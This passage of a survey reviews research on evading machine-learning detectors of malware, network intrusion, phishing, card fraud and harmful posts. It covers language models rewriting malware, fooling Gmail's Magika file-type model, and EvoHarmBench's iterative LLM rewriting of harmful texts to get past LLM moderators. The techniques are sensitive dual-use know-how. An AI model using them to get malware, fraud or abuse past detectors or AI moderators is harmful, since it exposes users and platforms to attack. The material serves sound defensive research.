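These results are several years old, and both detectors reappeared as baselines in a competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Entrants trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and were tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify for the two attack tracks, a detector could flag no more than 1% of harmless apps. In the first track, the attacker knew the features, could check the detector's score as often as needed, and could change up to 100 entries in an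 app's feature list. In the second, the attacker altered real app packages but knew nothing about the model or its features.

The table shows the percentage of 1,250 malicious apps that each detector caught. The figures come from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who built the winning entry, DeepTrust.

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Real apps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
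| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

DeepTrust passes an app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks, one of which makes the final classification, so an attacker cannot tell which network to deceive next. It won the first track by a wide margin but missed four out of five malicious apps at the highest attack strength. Its false-alarm rate was 0.98%, just within the limit, compared with 0.36% for DREBIN. This higher rate may explain a little of its lead.

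The far better result in the last column, 77.7%, was not an official entry. It also doesn't prove that real apps are that much harder to disguise than feature lists, because the attacker in that track knew much less as well. DREBIN failed almost completely in both tracks.

A third track, with no attacker, measured how well detectors performed as ordinary apps and malware changed from 2020 to 2022. DREBIN came first, slightly ahead of DeepTrust. Good performance on new malware evidently does not predict good performance against an attacker trying to evade the detector.

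### Adding harmless content to Windows programs

Attacks on Windows malware detectors vary in how much they change the file. The mildest fill unused space in the file or append bytes that never run to its end. Others copy material from harmless programs into new sections. The most invasive rewrite the machine code, for example by replacing instructions with equivalent ones. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), Lucas and colleagues automated such rewriting with a simple search that requires only the detector's score.

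Malware authors also use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and unpacks it when it runs. This hides the original code completely, but it can also make a file look suspicious. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs with a common tool, both of their detectors gave the packed files malicious scores. The researchers suspect that most packed programs in the training data were malicious, so the models had learned to associate packing with malware. Attackers are therefore better off making a file resemble ordinary software than packing it.

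Their own attack, GAMMA, does this with material from 75 sections of harmless programs. A list *s* records what fraction of each section to copy into the malware *x*, and the attack looks for the *s* that minimises

*f*(*x* ⊕ *s*) + λ · *C*(*s*)

Here *f* is the detector's malicious score, *x* ⊕ *s* is the program with the material added, and *C*(*s*) is the number of added bytes. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about size, since an extra megabyte alone may make a file look odd. The search starts from ten random lists, keeps the best, mixes pairs of them, makes a few random changes and repeats. The added material never runs, so the attacker doesn't need to test at each step whether the malware still works.

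The table shows the share of 500 malicious programs that the detectors still caught after about 500 queries per program, and the average amount added.

| Penalty on size (λ) | GBDT, new sections | GBDT, bytes at the end | MalConv, new sections | MalConv, bytes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14%, 1,227 KB | 28%, 941 KB | 4%, 935 KB | 6%, 927 KB |
| Medium | 22%, 643 KB | 33%, 413 KB | 10%, 487 KB | 6%, 511 KB |
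| High | 57%, 356 KB | 52%, 302 KB | 39%, 359 KB | 63%, 298 KB |

When an attacker adds new sections to a file to evade GBDT, halving the added material raises detection only from 14% to 22%. Cutting it by nearly half again raises detection to 57%. New sections generally work better against this detector than bytes added at the end of the file because they also change the features that describe the file's structure. Random bytes had almost no effect.

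Hiding the score from the attacker did not help much. When the detectors returned only a yes-or-no verdict, GBDT caught just 21% after 500 queries, with 830 KB added, and 31% after only 30 queries. An attacker who starts by adding a lot of harmless material is likely to evade detection immediately, and can use the remaining queries to reduce the amount added.

Demetrio and colleagues then submitted 200 of the programs they had altered to deceive GBDT to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. On average, 46.6 products flagged each original program and 34.5 flagged the altered version. Adding 50 KB of random bytes instead reduced the average to 40.8, so nearly half of the drop required no machine learning. The effect varied widely among products, with one's detection rate falling from 93.5% to 30.5% and another's from 83.5% to 73%.

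The same idea had already worked against a commercial product. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network for static analysis, by appending strings from a harmless program to malicious files. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the case as an adversarial attack actually carried out on such a network. Both this case and the VirusTotal results are too old to show much about the products on sale in 2026.

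None of these additions affects a behavioural detector, because the added content never runs. In 2018, Rosenberg and co-authors attacked behavioural detectors by adding API calls that accomplish nothing. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could filter out these calls, and that the method used to insert them is itself a known sign of malware.

### Rewriting by language models

An attacker with a program's source code can now ask a language model to rewrite it. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested this on ten Windows malware programs. The open-weight model Codestral-22B rewrote their functions one at a time under six kinds of instruction, such as simplifying the code or dividing it up differently, and a human expert fixed any code that would not compile. Of the 618 resulting variants, 449 triggered fewer of VirusTotal's antivirus products than the original did. For the smallest program, the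 share of products that detected it fell from 72% to 41% on average. For the larger programs whose variants all triggered fewer products than the original, the share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

A widely repeated figure of 91% success against a machine-learning detector comes from the same experiment, but it covers only one kind of instruction applied to one program. At a strict threshold, two of the three detectors considered missed all ten original programs, so there was nothing to evade, and the third caught four. The researchers applied six kinds of instruction to each of those four, and in 15 of the 24 combinations no variant evaded the detector. However, the rewriting did not use the detector's output, and an attacker who kept only the successful variants would do better.

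The model also often broke the malware. Variants counted as working if they made at least 96% of the original's API calls in the original order. Of the variants that fewer VirusTotal products detected, 20% to 86% worked, depending on the original program. Preserving function was the hardest constraint, as it is for other attacks on programs. Codestral-22B is weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer models probably break fewer variants.

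Rewriting doesn't seem to need a large model either. In *SecRL-Prune* (2026), code models compressed by 20% rewrote one function in each of three small malicious scripts, which lowered the number of detections on VirusTotal.

*Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) tested Android malware classifiers that use function call graphs. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 60% in some cases when a language model had rewritten the malware. These classifiers decide which family a malicious app belongs to, not whether it is malicious, so the drop does not mean that the apps would have passed as harmless. Tran and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite the training examples too, which improved accuracy on unseen rewrites by up to 10%. Deleting nodes and arrows at random, the usual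 way to vary the graphs, was less effective because the results did not resemble real programs.

### Misrouted attachments in Gmail

The attacks described so far fool the model that classifies programs as malicious or benign. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) instead got malware through Gmail by fooling a different model.

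Running Gmail's best malware scanners on every attachment would take too much computing power. Gmail first runs a fast check for known malware. Software then identifies the type of file and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. One of the tools that identify files is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. It reads 1,536 bytes of the file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner built for other threats instead of the PDF scanner, which might have caught it easily. An attacker may therefore get malware past the whole system by fooling Magika, even if the PDF scanner is robust. Magika's developers had never claimed that it would withstand attack.

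Gmail ran Magika with the same parameters that Google had published, so the attacker had white-box access. Nasr and colleagues adapted a method for attacking language models that uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. When they did not require the altered files to still open, changing 5 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time.

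They then limited the changes to bytes that a file can lose without harm, such as those in comments, and tried seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word. The attack now needed to change 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and it always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes. The problem-space constraints made the attack only slightly harder, because most formats have plenty of room for bytes that no program uses.

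These percentages are for fooling Magika, not for delivering malware. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the full attack once, with Gmail's permission and between their own accounts. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect and altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools. They also removed its file extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with a PDF extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file, which opened normally on Ubuntu Linux. On some other systems, the victim would have had to restore the extension first.

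Replacing Google's published model with a private one would do little to stop attackers who train many substitute models. When Nasr and colleagues trained a private version from a different random starting point, attacks that were built on one substitute and changed 10 bytes succeeded only 35% of the time. Searching for changes that fooled many substitutes at once raised success close to the white-box level. Having the model read different parts of the file also failed once the attacker had enough substitutes. Adversarial training worked only against attacks no larger than those used in training, and training against 15 changed bytes reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

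The defence Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses many rounds, to each 16-byte block. Without the key, an attacker cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs, but after a single round the model can still learn to recognise file types. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

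The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 changed bytes to 20% with 50 reflects both the scrambling and the attacker's loss of access to the model's parameters. Someone who obtained the key and the parameters could still succeed, and so might someone able to send Gmail very many test files. Changing 50 bytes is also easy, since nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment and, in most common formats, an attacker can freely change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048. Nasr and colleagues found that changing many bytes can still fool the defended model, even with random values.

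## Evading detectors of intrusion, phishing and fraud

Malware authors can often get a copy of the detector they want to evade and test files against it in private. Intruders, phishers and card thieves usually get less feedback. A network detector sends its alerts to the network's own staff, a blocked phishing page may simply get no visitors, and a bank only approves or declines a payment. How well these attackers can evade detection depends largely on how much they can learn from this limited feedback.

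### Network flows

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of attack, such as a flood of connection requests or an infected computer contacting its controller. Encryption hides the contents of most traffic, so many systems instead classify flows, each of which is the series of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. A flow's features typically include its duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, packet sizes and the time between packets.

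These features depend on one another. Suppose an infected computer sends 10 packets totalling 4,000 bytes over two seconds, an average of 400 bytes per packet and 5 packets per second. If the attacker adds ten 40-byte packets in the same two seconds, the total rises to 4,400 bytes, the average size falls to 220 bytes and the rate doubles. The gaps between packets also get shorter, and the receiving machine may send extra replies, which changes the features of the return traffic.

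The attacker controls only some of the traffic features that a network intrusion detector uses. Adding, padding and delaying packets is fairly safe, but a packet cannot be sent before it has been created. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the machine under attack determines the size and timing of its own replies. Other features, such as the protocol number, have only a few valid values.

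An attack that changes each feature separately, as PGD does, can produce values that no real traffic could have. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) gives the example of a detector that uses both the shortest and the longest gap between packets. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.30 seconds, and the attack may change each by 0.15 seconds. It could raise the shortest gap to 0.25 seconds and lower the longest to 0.15, making the shortest gap longer than the longest.

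Other changes are possible in principle, but the attacker cannot make them. For example, a 10-second flow at 50 packets per second contains 500 packets. Lowering the rate to 40 packets per second over the same 10 seconds would require removing 100 packets, which an attacker who can only add packets cannot do.

### The argument that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy first circulated their paper in 2023 and revised it in March 2026. They argue that most published attacks on intrusion detectors would fail outside the laboratory. An attacker must alter either the detector's list of features or the packets themselves. Outsiders cannot reach the feature list, and anyone with enough access to the detector to test inputs freely could use trial and error instead of gradients. Someone who alters packets has to keep the attack working and also has to know which features the detector computes.

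Their review of research since 2022 found three approaches that might work in practice, each with a catch:

- Blind changes, such as random padding, need no knowledge of the detector. They can also make an attack easier to detect, and the attacker gets no warning of this.
- Side channels, such as response times and dropped packets, may reveal how the detector is reacting. These signals also vary with the load on the network, and collecting them takes a long time.
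- A substitute model needs suitable training data. The botnet study that elShehaby and Matrawy discuss gave the attacker half of the target's training set.

They also tested the effect of retraining. Real detectors need regular updates because normal traffic changes, so an attacker's knowledge of the model goes out of date. Using a public dataset of traffic from 2018, they retrained three detectors daily on a random sample of all the traffic collected so far. The attacker had full knowledge of each model on the first day and could change the input features directly, but kept using the first day's gradients afterwards. The table shows the detectors' accuracy in per cent under PGD.

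| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 99.7 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Convolutional network | 99.7 | 58.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8 | 15.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Accuracy overstates the recovery. The plain network caught practically all malicious flows before the attack, 50% when the attack used current gradients, 90% when the gradients were a day old and 86% when they were two days old. An out-of-date attack therefore still hid at least one malicious flow in ten. The convolutional network missed only 8% of malicious flows, and its low score came instead from false alarms. It raised a great many because the researchers had also altered the harmless flows, which an intruder does not normally control.

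The linear model's full recovery is surprising because its new training data overlapped with the old, so the old attack would be expected to keep some of its effect. More importantly, the attacker in this test never updated the attack. The experiment therefore shows only that old gradients become less effective, not that retraining stops evasion. elShehaby and Matrawy expect blind changes to survive retraining because they use no gradients.

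### A "no-defense defense"

In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether a detector's design alone can make it resistant to attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, they compared about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the 2018 data. They varied the number of hidden layers (one to five), the number of features (12 to 123) and the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. The attacker again had the gradients and could change features directly.

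On average, attacks succeeded more often as networks got deeper. Using fewer features made networks harder to attack, but only down to a point. With 12 features, attacks at some strengths worked better than with 30, probably because every change affected a feature that mattered. The best combination was one hidden layer, about 30 features and the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. At the highest attack strength, where numerical features could move by half a standard deviation, fewer than 30% of attacks on this network succeeded. Networks with four or five layers, all 123 features and adversarial training did worse, with attack success rates above 50% and 60%. The small network was also quick to train and classified ordinary traffic almost perfectly.

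This advice is useful for anyone building a detector, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of configurations suggests. The comparison with adversarial training changes the network's depth and features at the same time, so it cannot show whether a small network would also gain from adversarial training. Having fewer features also helps partly because the attacker's small changes add up over 30 features instead of 123.

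elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, the lack of a useful slope that also stalled the early attacks on PDF detectors. An attacker who uses transfer or watches which traffic gets through doesn't need the slope, and the study tested neither method.

### Attacks made of real packets

Jin and Apostolaki built PANTS to find only feature changes that real packets can produce. It first runs an ordinary attack on the features and ranks them by how much the attack changed them. A constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist, then searches for a packet sequence that has the new value of the top-ranked feature. PANTS adds the next feature and tries again, dropping any feature that makes the problem unsolvable. It then recomputes the features of each sequence found and checks whether the classifier mislabels it.

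The solver also enforces the threat model. Jin and Apostolaki let an attacker at one end of the connection add delays of up to 20% of the flow's duration, insert up to 20 extra packets, and pad up to 20% of existing packets, in one direction only. An attacker along the route could only delay packets.

Across all tests the median success rate was 35%, compared with 20% for Amoeba and 10% for BAP, two earlier attacks. Success rates varied widely, and against one transformer, the type of network behind language models, an attacker at the end of the connection succeeded almost every time. When the task was identifying mobile apps, most attacks built against one type of model also worked more than half the time against another, so an attacker does not always need full knowledge of the target.

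These results show that evasive features can correspond to real traffic. They don't settle the dispute about intrusion detection, because PANTS attacked classifiers that recognise VPN traffic, mobile apps and video quality. Delaying a network attack that has to arrive quickly is also different from delaying a video call.

### Learning from what gets through

The strongest evidence against elShehaby and Matrawy is that outsiders can learn what an intrusion detector has decided when it blocks traffic. Their claim that detectors give outsiders no feedback is true of systems that only alert staff. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called NetMasquerade that uses this feedback. The attacker sends harmless probes, with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack, to a machine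 behind the detector. If the machine replies, the probe got through.

NetMasquerade uses two models. The first, trained on more than a million ordinary flows, learns which packet sizes and gaps between packets usually occur together. The second, smaller model chooses where to change or insert a packet, and the first fills in realistic values. The second model is trained by reinforcement learning. It gains reward when a probe gets past the detector and loses reward for changing the flow too much or weakening the attack, for example by slowing a flood.

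Liu and colleagues replayed 12 kinds of attack against six published detectors. On average, 96.65% of the malicious flows evaded detection after at most ten changes each. Random changes to timing let only 11% to 22% through. Adding extra packets raised this to between 39% and 53%, which suggests that random changes are a more serious threat than their simplicity implies.

The attack usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes, which Liu and colleagues say is too few to trigger an alarm in common products. When 5% of the feedback was wrong, the success rate fell by about six percentage points. A certified defence did not help, because its proof covered only small changes to features, and one inserted packet can exceed that limit.

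This learning assumes that the detector stays the same, so retraining should make it harder. But on the researchers' test network the learning typically took about an hour, and a detector retrained once a day would usually not change in that time. Attackers may also be able to keep up with retraining. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested attacks on censorship classifiers and let both sides retrain for four rounds, after which 43.5% of attacks still made blocked traffic look like a chosen permitted application.

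In that test, the attacker saw all of the first packets in a connection before choosing any changes. In live traffic, each packet must be sent before the later ones exist. When Wu and colleagues enforced this, average success fell from 82.0% to 33.2% on one dataset and from 81.8% to 5.6% on another. Results from attacks that edit complete recordings are therefore probably better than an attacker could achieve during a real exchange. The drop may be smaller for an intruder who only needs to look harmless, which is easier than imitating one particular application. It may also be smaller for one who writes all the outgoing packets and so knows them in advance.

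Whether intrusion evasion is practical depends on the detector. The sceptics are probably right that an outsider has little use for gradients against a system that silently alerts staff. But NetMasquerade needs no gradients against a detector that visibly blocks traffic, and elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 revision does not discuss this attack. Neither side has tested its position on a live network. Liu and colleagues used recorded attacks and ran the detectors themselves, setting thresholds for the best overall score instead of a very low false-alarm rate.

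### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a trusted site, such as a bank's, to collect passwords or card details. Detectors use features of the page's address, code and rendered image. The address features are its length, the number of dots and the age of the domain name. The code features are where the links lead, whether parts of the page are hidden and which server receives the password. The image features are the layout and logo that the victim sees.

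A phisher writes the whole page and can change much of the code without the victim noticing. Suppose 8 of a page's 10 links lead to other sites because the phisher copied them from the real bank. If the detector treats this 80% share as suspicious, the phisher can lower it to 20% by adding 30 invisible links to the page's own site. This is easy, but it adds hidden elements and makes the page longer, and the detector may measure both. The phisher cannot use the bank's real address or disguise the age of a newly registered domain.

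In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) distinguished changes to a web page from changes to the features a detector computes from it, which require access to the detector. They argued that feature changes are still worth testing, but that real phishers would prefer easy changes to the page. Their most realistic attacks reduced detection by a small but statistically significant 3% to 10%, which may still be worthwhile for someone who sends thousands of links.

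The original study found no statistically significant loss for some detectors and called them immune. That result doesn't prove there was no effect, and a different low-effort change might have worked. Combining the two kinds of change was far more damaging. In the extended study, *Multi-SpacePhish* (2022), it reduced one detection rate from 95% to zero, but only for an attacker who could also interfere with the features.

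Phishing detectors that analyze a page's appearance are harder to fool with hidden code. Many find the logo, match it to a stored list of brands and check whether the page's address belongs to that brand. To evade such a detector, the phisher has to alter the logo enough to prevent a match but not so much that the victim stops trusting it. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Logo-based Phishing Website Detectors with Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a network to produce such logos without knowledge of the target detector. Up to 95% of the logos evaded detection, and people in a user study saw no significant difference from the originals.

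Multimodal language models can judge a web page's image, text and address together. In *From ML to LLM*, Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) added typical phishing features to copies of legitimate pages, which sharply reduced detection by three specialised detectors. A detector based on a multimodal language model did better but still missed some pages. That model is more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how detectors built on the models of late 2026 would perform.

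A phishing page must also deceive its victim. In a user study in a dissertation by Yuan, one of the SpacePhish researchers, people were more likely to notice altered phishing pages when these contained typos. A misspelled brand name may get past a text filter but make the targeted customer suspicious.

### Payment fraud

A single payment contains little information, perhaps an amount, a time, a shop and a country. A $300 payment may be normal for one customer but unusual for another. Fraud detectors therefore add features that summarise the customer's history, such as average spending over the past month, the number of payments in the last hour and the distance from the previous purchase.

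Suppose a customer made 20 payments in the past month, averaging $40 with a standard deviation of $15. A simple detector blocks any payment more than three standard deviations above the average, which puts the limit at $85. A thief who wants to spend $900 on the customer's stolen card must split it into smaller payments, which takes 12 payments at $80 each. If more than four payments a day would also trigger the detector, the thief needs three days, and the customer may notice and cancel the card.

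But the thief's payments also become part of the history. After four payments of $80, the average is about $47 and the standard deviation about $20, so the limit rises to about $107. Larger fraudulent payments now look normal, even though the model hasn't changed. A bank can slow this by using a longer history or leaving out recent payments, but the detector then adapts more slowly when an honest customer's spending changes.

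An investigator can check a suspicious payment within hours, but the bank may not find out about a fraud that its detector missed until the customer reads a statement and complains. Until then, the payment is labelled legitimate in the training data. Frequent retraining therefore helps less than it does with network traffic, because the newest examples have the least reliable labels.

There is less research on evading fraud detectors, partly because banks rarely share data. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) used two datasets from real banks in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Their attacker trained a substitute model and used it to choose fraudulent payments that looked legitimate. Between 60% and 100% of these payments evaded detection, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the detector made little difference unless the attacker knew everything, so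 keeping the model secret offered less protection than a bank might expect.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier attacks require a fraudster to know too much. They assumed a weaker attacker, who uses reinforcement learning to find payments that get past the detector. The attacker has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that already work, because every trial risks losing money or a card. The method worked against two detectors on three datasets. It is harder to say how many stolen cards it would use up at a real bank, because the bank may respond to a few odd payments by blocking the card, calling the customer or changing its rules.

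### What holds each attacker back

| Attacker | Feedback | Cost of disguise | How features are tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Replies, if the detector blocks traffic | Delays and padding can weaken the attack | One extra packet changes counts, sizes, rates and gaps |
| Phisher | Whether a filter or browser blocks the page | The page may stop convincing victims | Added code changes link shares and page length |
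| Card thief | Approval or refusal | Smaller payments bring in less before the owner notices | Each payment changes the customer's history |

Defenders can make evasion harder by choosing features that an attacker cannot change without losing something, such as the victim machine's replies, a domain's age or the total spent in a week. It is more difficult to hide a detector's decisions, which attackers can use as feedback. A bank reveals its decision when it refuses a payment, as does a network detector when it drops packets. A detector that only alerts staff keeps its decision hidden, but the attack continues until somebody reads the alert.

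## Evading bot detection and content moderation on social platforms

People who post abuse, spam or false stories usually learn quickly whether a platform's models have caught them, because the post disappears or the account stops working. They can then reword the post or open another account, but the new version must still have the intended effect on people, such as frightening the target of a threat or convincing users that a fake account belongs to a real person.

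### What a platform can examine

A platform's models draw on three kinds of evidence: the text or images an account posts; its behaviour, including its age, its posting times and how often it repeats itself; and its connections, meaning whom it follows, who follows it and who replies. Suppose an account opened yesterday posts the same polite sentence and web link 200 times in an hour. The sentence looks harmless, but the account's behaviour looks suspicious, and so do its connections if its only followers are accounts opened on the same day.

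Some of the evidence used to detect bots is easier to fake than the rest. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, treat an account's creation date and number of followers as hard to change, and its posts and the list of accounts it follows as easy to change. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, agree about posts but consider network connections hard to establish. Both can be right, because following a stranger takes one click but getting the stranger to follow back takes some effort.

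### Characters, words and sentences

Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, sort attacks on text by the size of the unit that the attacker changes:

- Character-level attacks add, delete or swap letters. Some replace a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same.
- Word-level attacks replace a word with a near equivalent.
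- Sentence-level attacks add, delete or paraphrase whole sentences.

A person reads straight past a doubled letter, but a model that learned the correct spelling may not recognise the word at all.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects results and examples from earlier research. In a 2024 test, look-alike letters and invisible characters cut the accuracy of one hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%. A sentence-level attack reworded "I want to kill you" as "I would love to send you to heaven today". A detector classified the new sentence as harmless, though most people would still read it as a threat.

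Another of their examples is less convincing because it replaces a sexist insult with "knuckleheads", which is milder and insults nobody in particular. A detector that lets the new sentence through may be right. Tests of text evasion therefore have to check that readers still get the original message, just as tests of malware evasion check that the program still runs.

### Google's Perspective

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. Publishers including the New York Times used it to sort comments for human moderators. In February 2017, soon after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues typed nine of the service's sample insults into its public demonstration page (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The originals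 scored between 79% and 91%. With small misspellings, or a dot or spaces inside the offensive words, they scored between 2% and 20%.

An altered word that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could build and reuse a dictionary of altered insults. Hosseini and colleagues thought training the model on every variant of every word was impractical. A spelling checker would catch many of the changes but might raise more false alarms.

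The model also rated harmless comments as toxic. Adding "not" to the same nine samples, so that "they are stupid" became "they are not stupid", still produced toxicity scores between 65% and 84%. A comment defending someone against an insult could therefore score almost as high as the insult itself.

These results are nearly ten years old, but Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, found that Perspective still handled negation badly. Their correction splits a comment into segments and scores each one. If a segment contains a negation and its score *s* is above 0.5, they replace *s* with 1 − *s*. They then average the segment scores, weighted by word count. In their example, "not an idiot" scores 0.932, which the correction changes to 0.068, and the whole comment scores about 0.1. They report that their method scored 800 negated comments better than machine learning alone.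 But they made those comments by putting "not" in front of toxic words, so the test favours their rule. Many real insults also contain "not", and the rule could wrongly lower their scores.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Sites that relied on the API will need another model, and many platforms already use general language models for moderation.

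### Rewriting over several rounds

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested how such models cope with an attacker who keeps revising. Jian and colleagues started from 5,002 Chinese texts that had got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms but that users later reported. The writers had already disguised these texts, for example by using words that sound alike, splitting characters into parts or writing in code. The texts cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures users to other sites. Jian and colleagues sorted them into 229 clusters of up to 25 texts with similar messages and disguises.

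The attack develops one rewriting strategy for each cluster. In every round, a language model rewrites all the texts in the cluster according to the current strategy. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason. A comparison model rates from 0 to 1 how recognisable the original harmful message still is. Another model then studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The score for a cluster of *n* texts is

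(1/*n*) Σ *b* · *c*

where *b* is 1 if the rewrite passed and 0 if not, and *c* is the comparison model's rating. Suppose a cluster has three texts. Two rewrites pass, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and the moderator blocks the third. The strategy scores (0.9 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.43. Making the second rewrite clearer would raise the score, provided that it still passed.

Jian and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful if it passed with a rating of at least 0.5. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts that got through seven leading models.

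| Moderator | No rewriting | After 12 rounds | After 12 rounds, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 62.5 |

The figures in the first column are high because every text had already evaded a real platform's moderation. Rewriting the texts roughly doubled the misses, with most of the increase in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, perhaps because an insult has to be easy to understand to hurt someone, while people looking for a gambling site will make an effort to decode an advertisement.

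Jian and colleagues also tested six small open models, three of them in a version trained on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. On average, the models missed 91.2% of the harmful texts. The extra training helped one model slightly, cutting its miss rate from 92.2% to 89.1%, but did not help the other two.

The 80.3% may be too low. People who checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation recognised the harm in 77% of those the benchmark had rejected as too obscure, compared with 84% of those it had counted as successes.

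In other ways the test favours the attacker. Few platforms explain each refusal, and trying 12 strategies on 25 texts takes about 300 posts, which might well get an account suspended. The results also depend heavily on the rewriting model. The main results use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Jian and colleagues picked because it seldom refuses. When the smaller Qwen3-32B did the rewriting, 39.9% of texts got past Gemini 3.1 Pro, barely more than the 37.1% that had passed unaltered. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, only 12.3% got past, mostly because it refused or answered with warnings.

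An attacker could avoid the suspensions by practising on a different model. When Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini and tested them on one of the other two, 49% to 55% still went undetected. That is well below 73%, but well above the 32% to 37% that these models missed with no rewriting.

### A defence that rewords the post

Chai and colleagues proposed a defence in December 2025 that also uses rewriting. An attacker has usually found one wording that fools the detector, and other wordings of the same message probably don't. So a language model rewords each post several times, the detector scores the original and every rewording, and the system averages the scores. Suppose a disguised threat scores 0.3 and five rewordings score 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The average of all six is 0.68, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags the post.

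Chai and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct verdict has a lower limit, which rises with the number of rewordings. They assume that the detector judges most wordings correctly and that the language model has understood the disguised post. EvoHarmBench gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, at least for heavily coded Chinese text.

They tested the idea on hate speech, on posts from a white supremacist forum and on rumours, using one attack for each level of text and one that combines levels. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the rumour data, a set of 6,425 tweets about news events. BERT is an older language model that researchers often use as a classifier.

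| Attack | BERT alone | BERT with rewordings | Five models with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters (DeepWordBug) | 56.9 | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| Words (TFAdjusted) | 58.3 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Sentences (TREPAT) | 43.6 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Several levels (ExplainDrive) | 75.0 | 31.9 | 19.7 |

Rewording helps less against sentence-level attacks than against misspellings. That makes sense, because a rewording corrects the spelling but may keep the attacker's euphemism.

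The full system, ARHOCD, also gives less weight to models whose scores vary widely from one wording to the next, and to wordings on which the models disagree. It uses adversarial training for both the models and the weighting. On rumours, its accuracy was 85.6% under the three kinds of attack used in training and 82.9% under ExplainDrive, which was not. Without adversarial training, both figures were about four percentage points lower. Labelling every tweet "not a rumour" would give about 63% accuracy.

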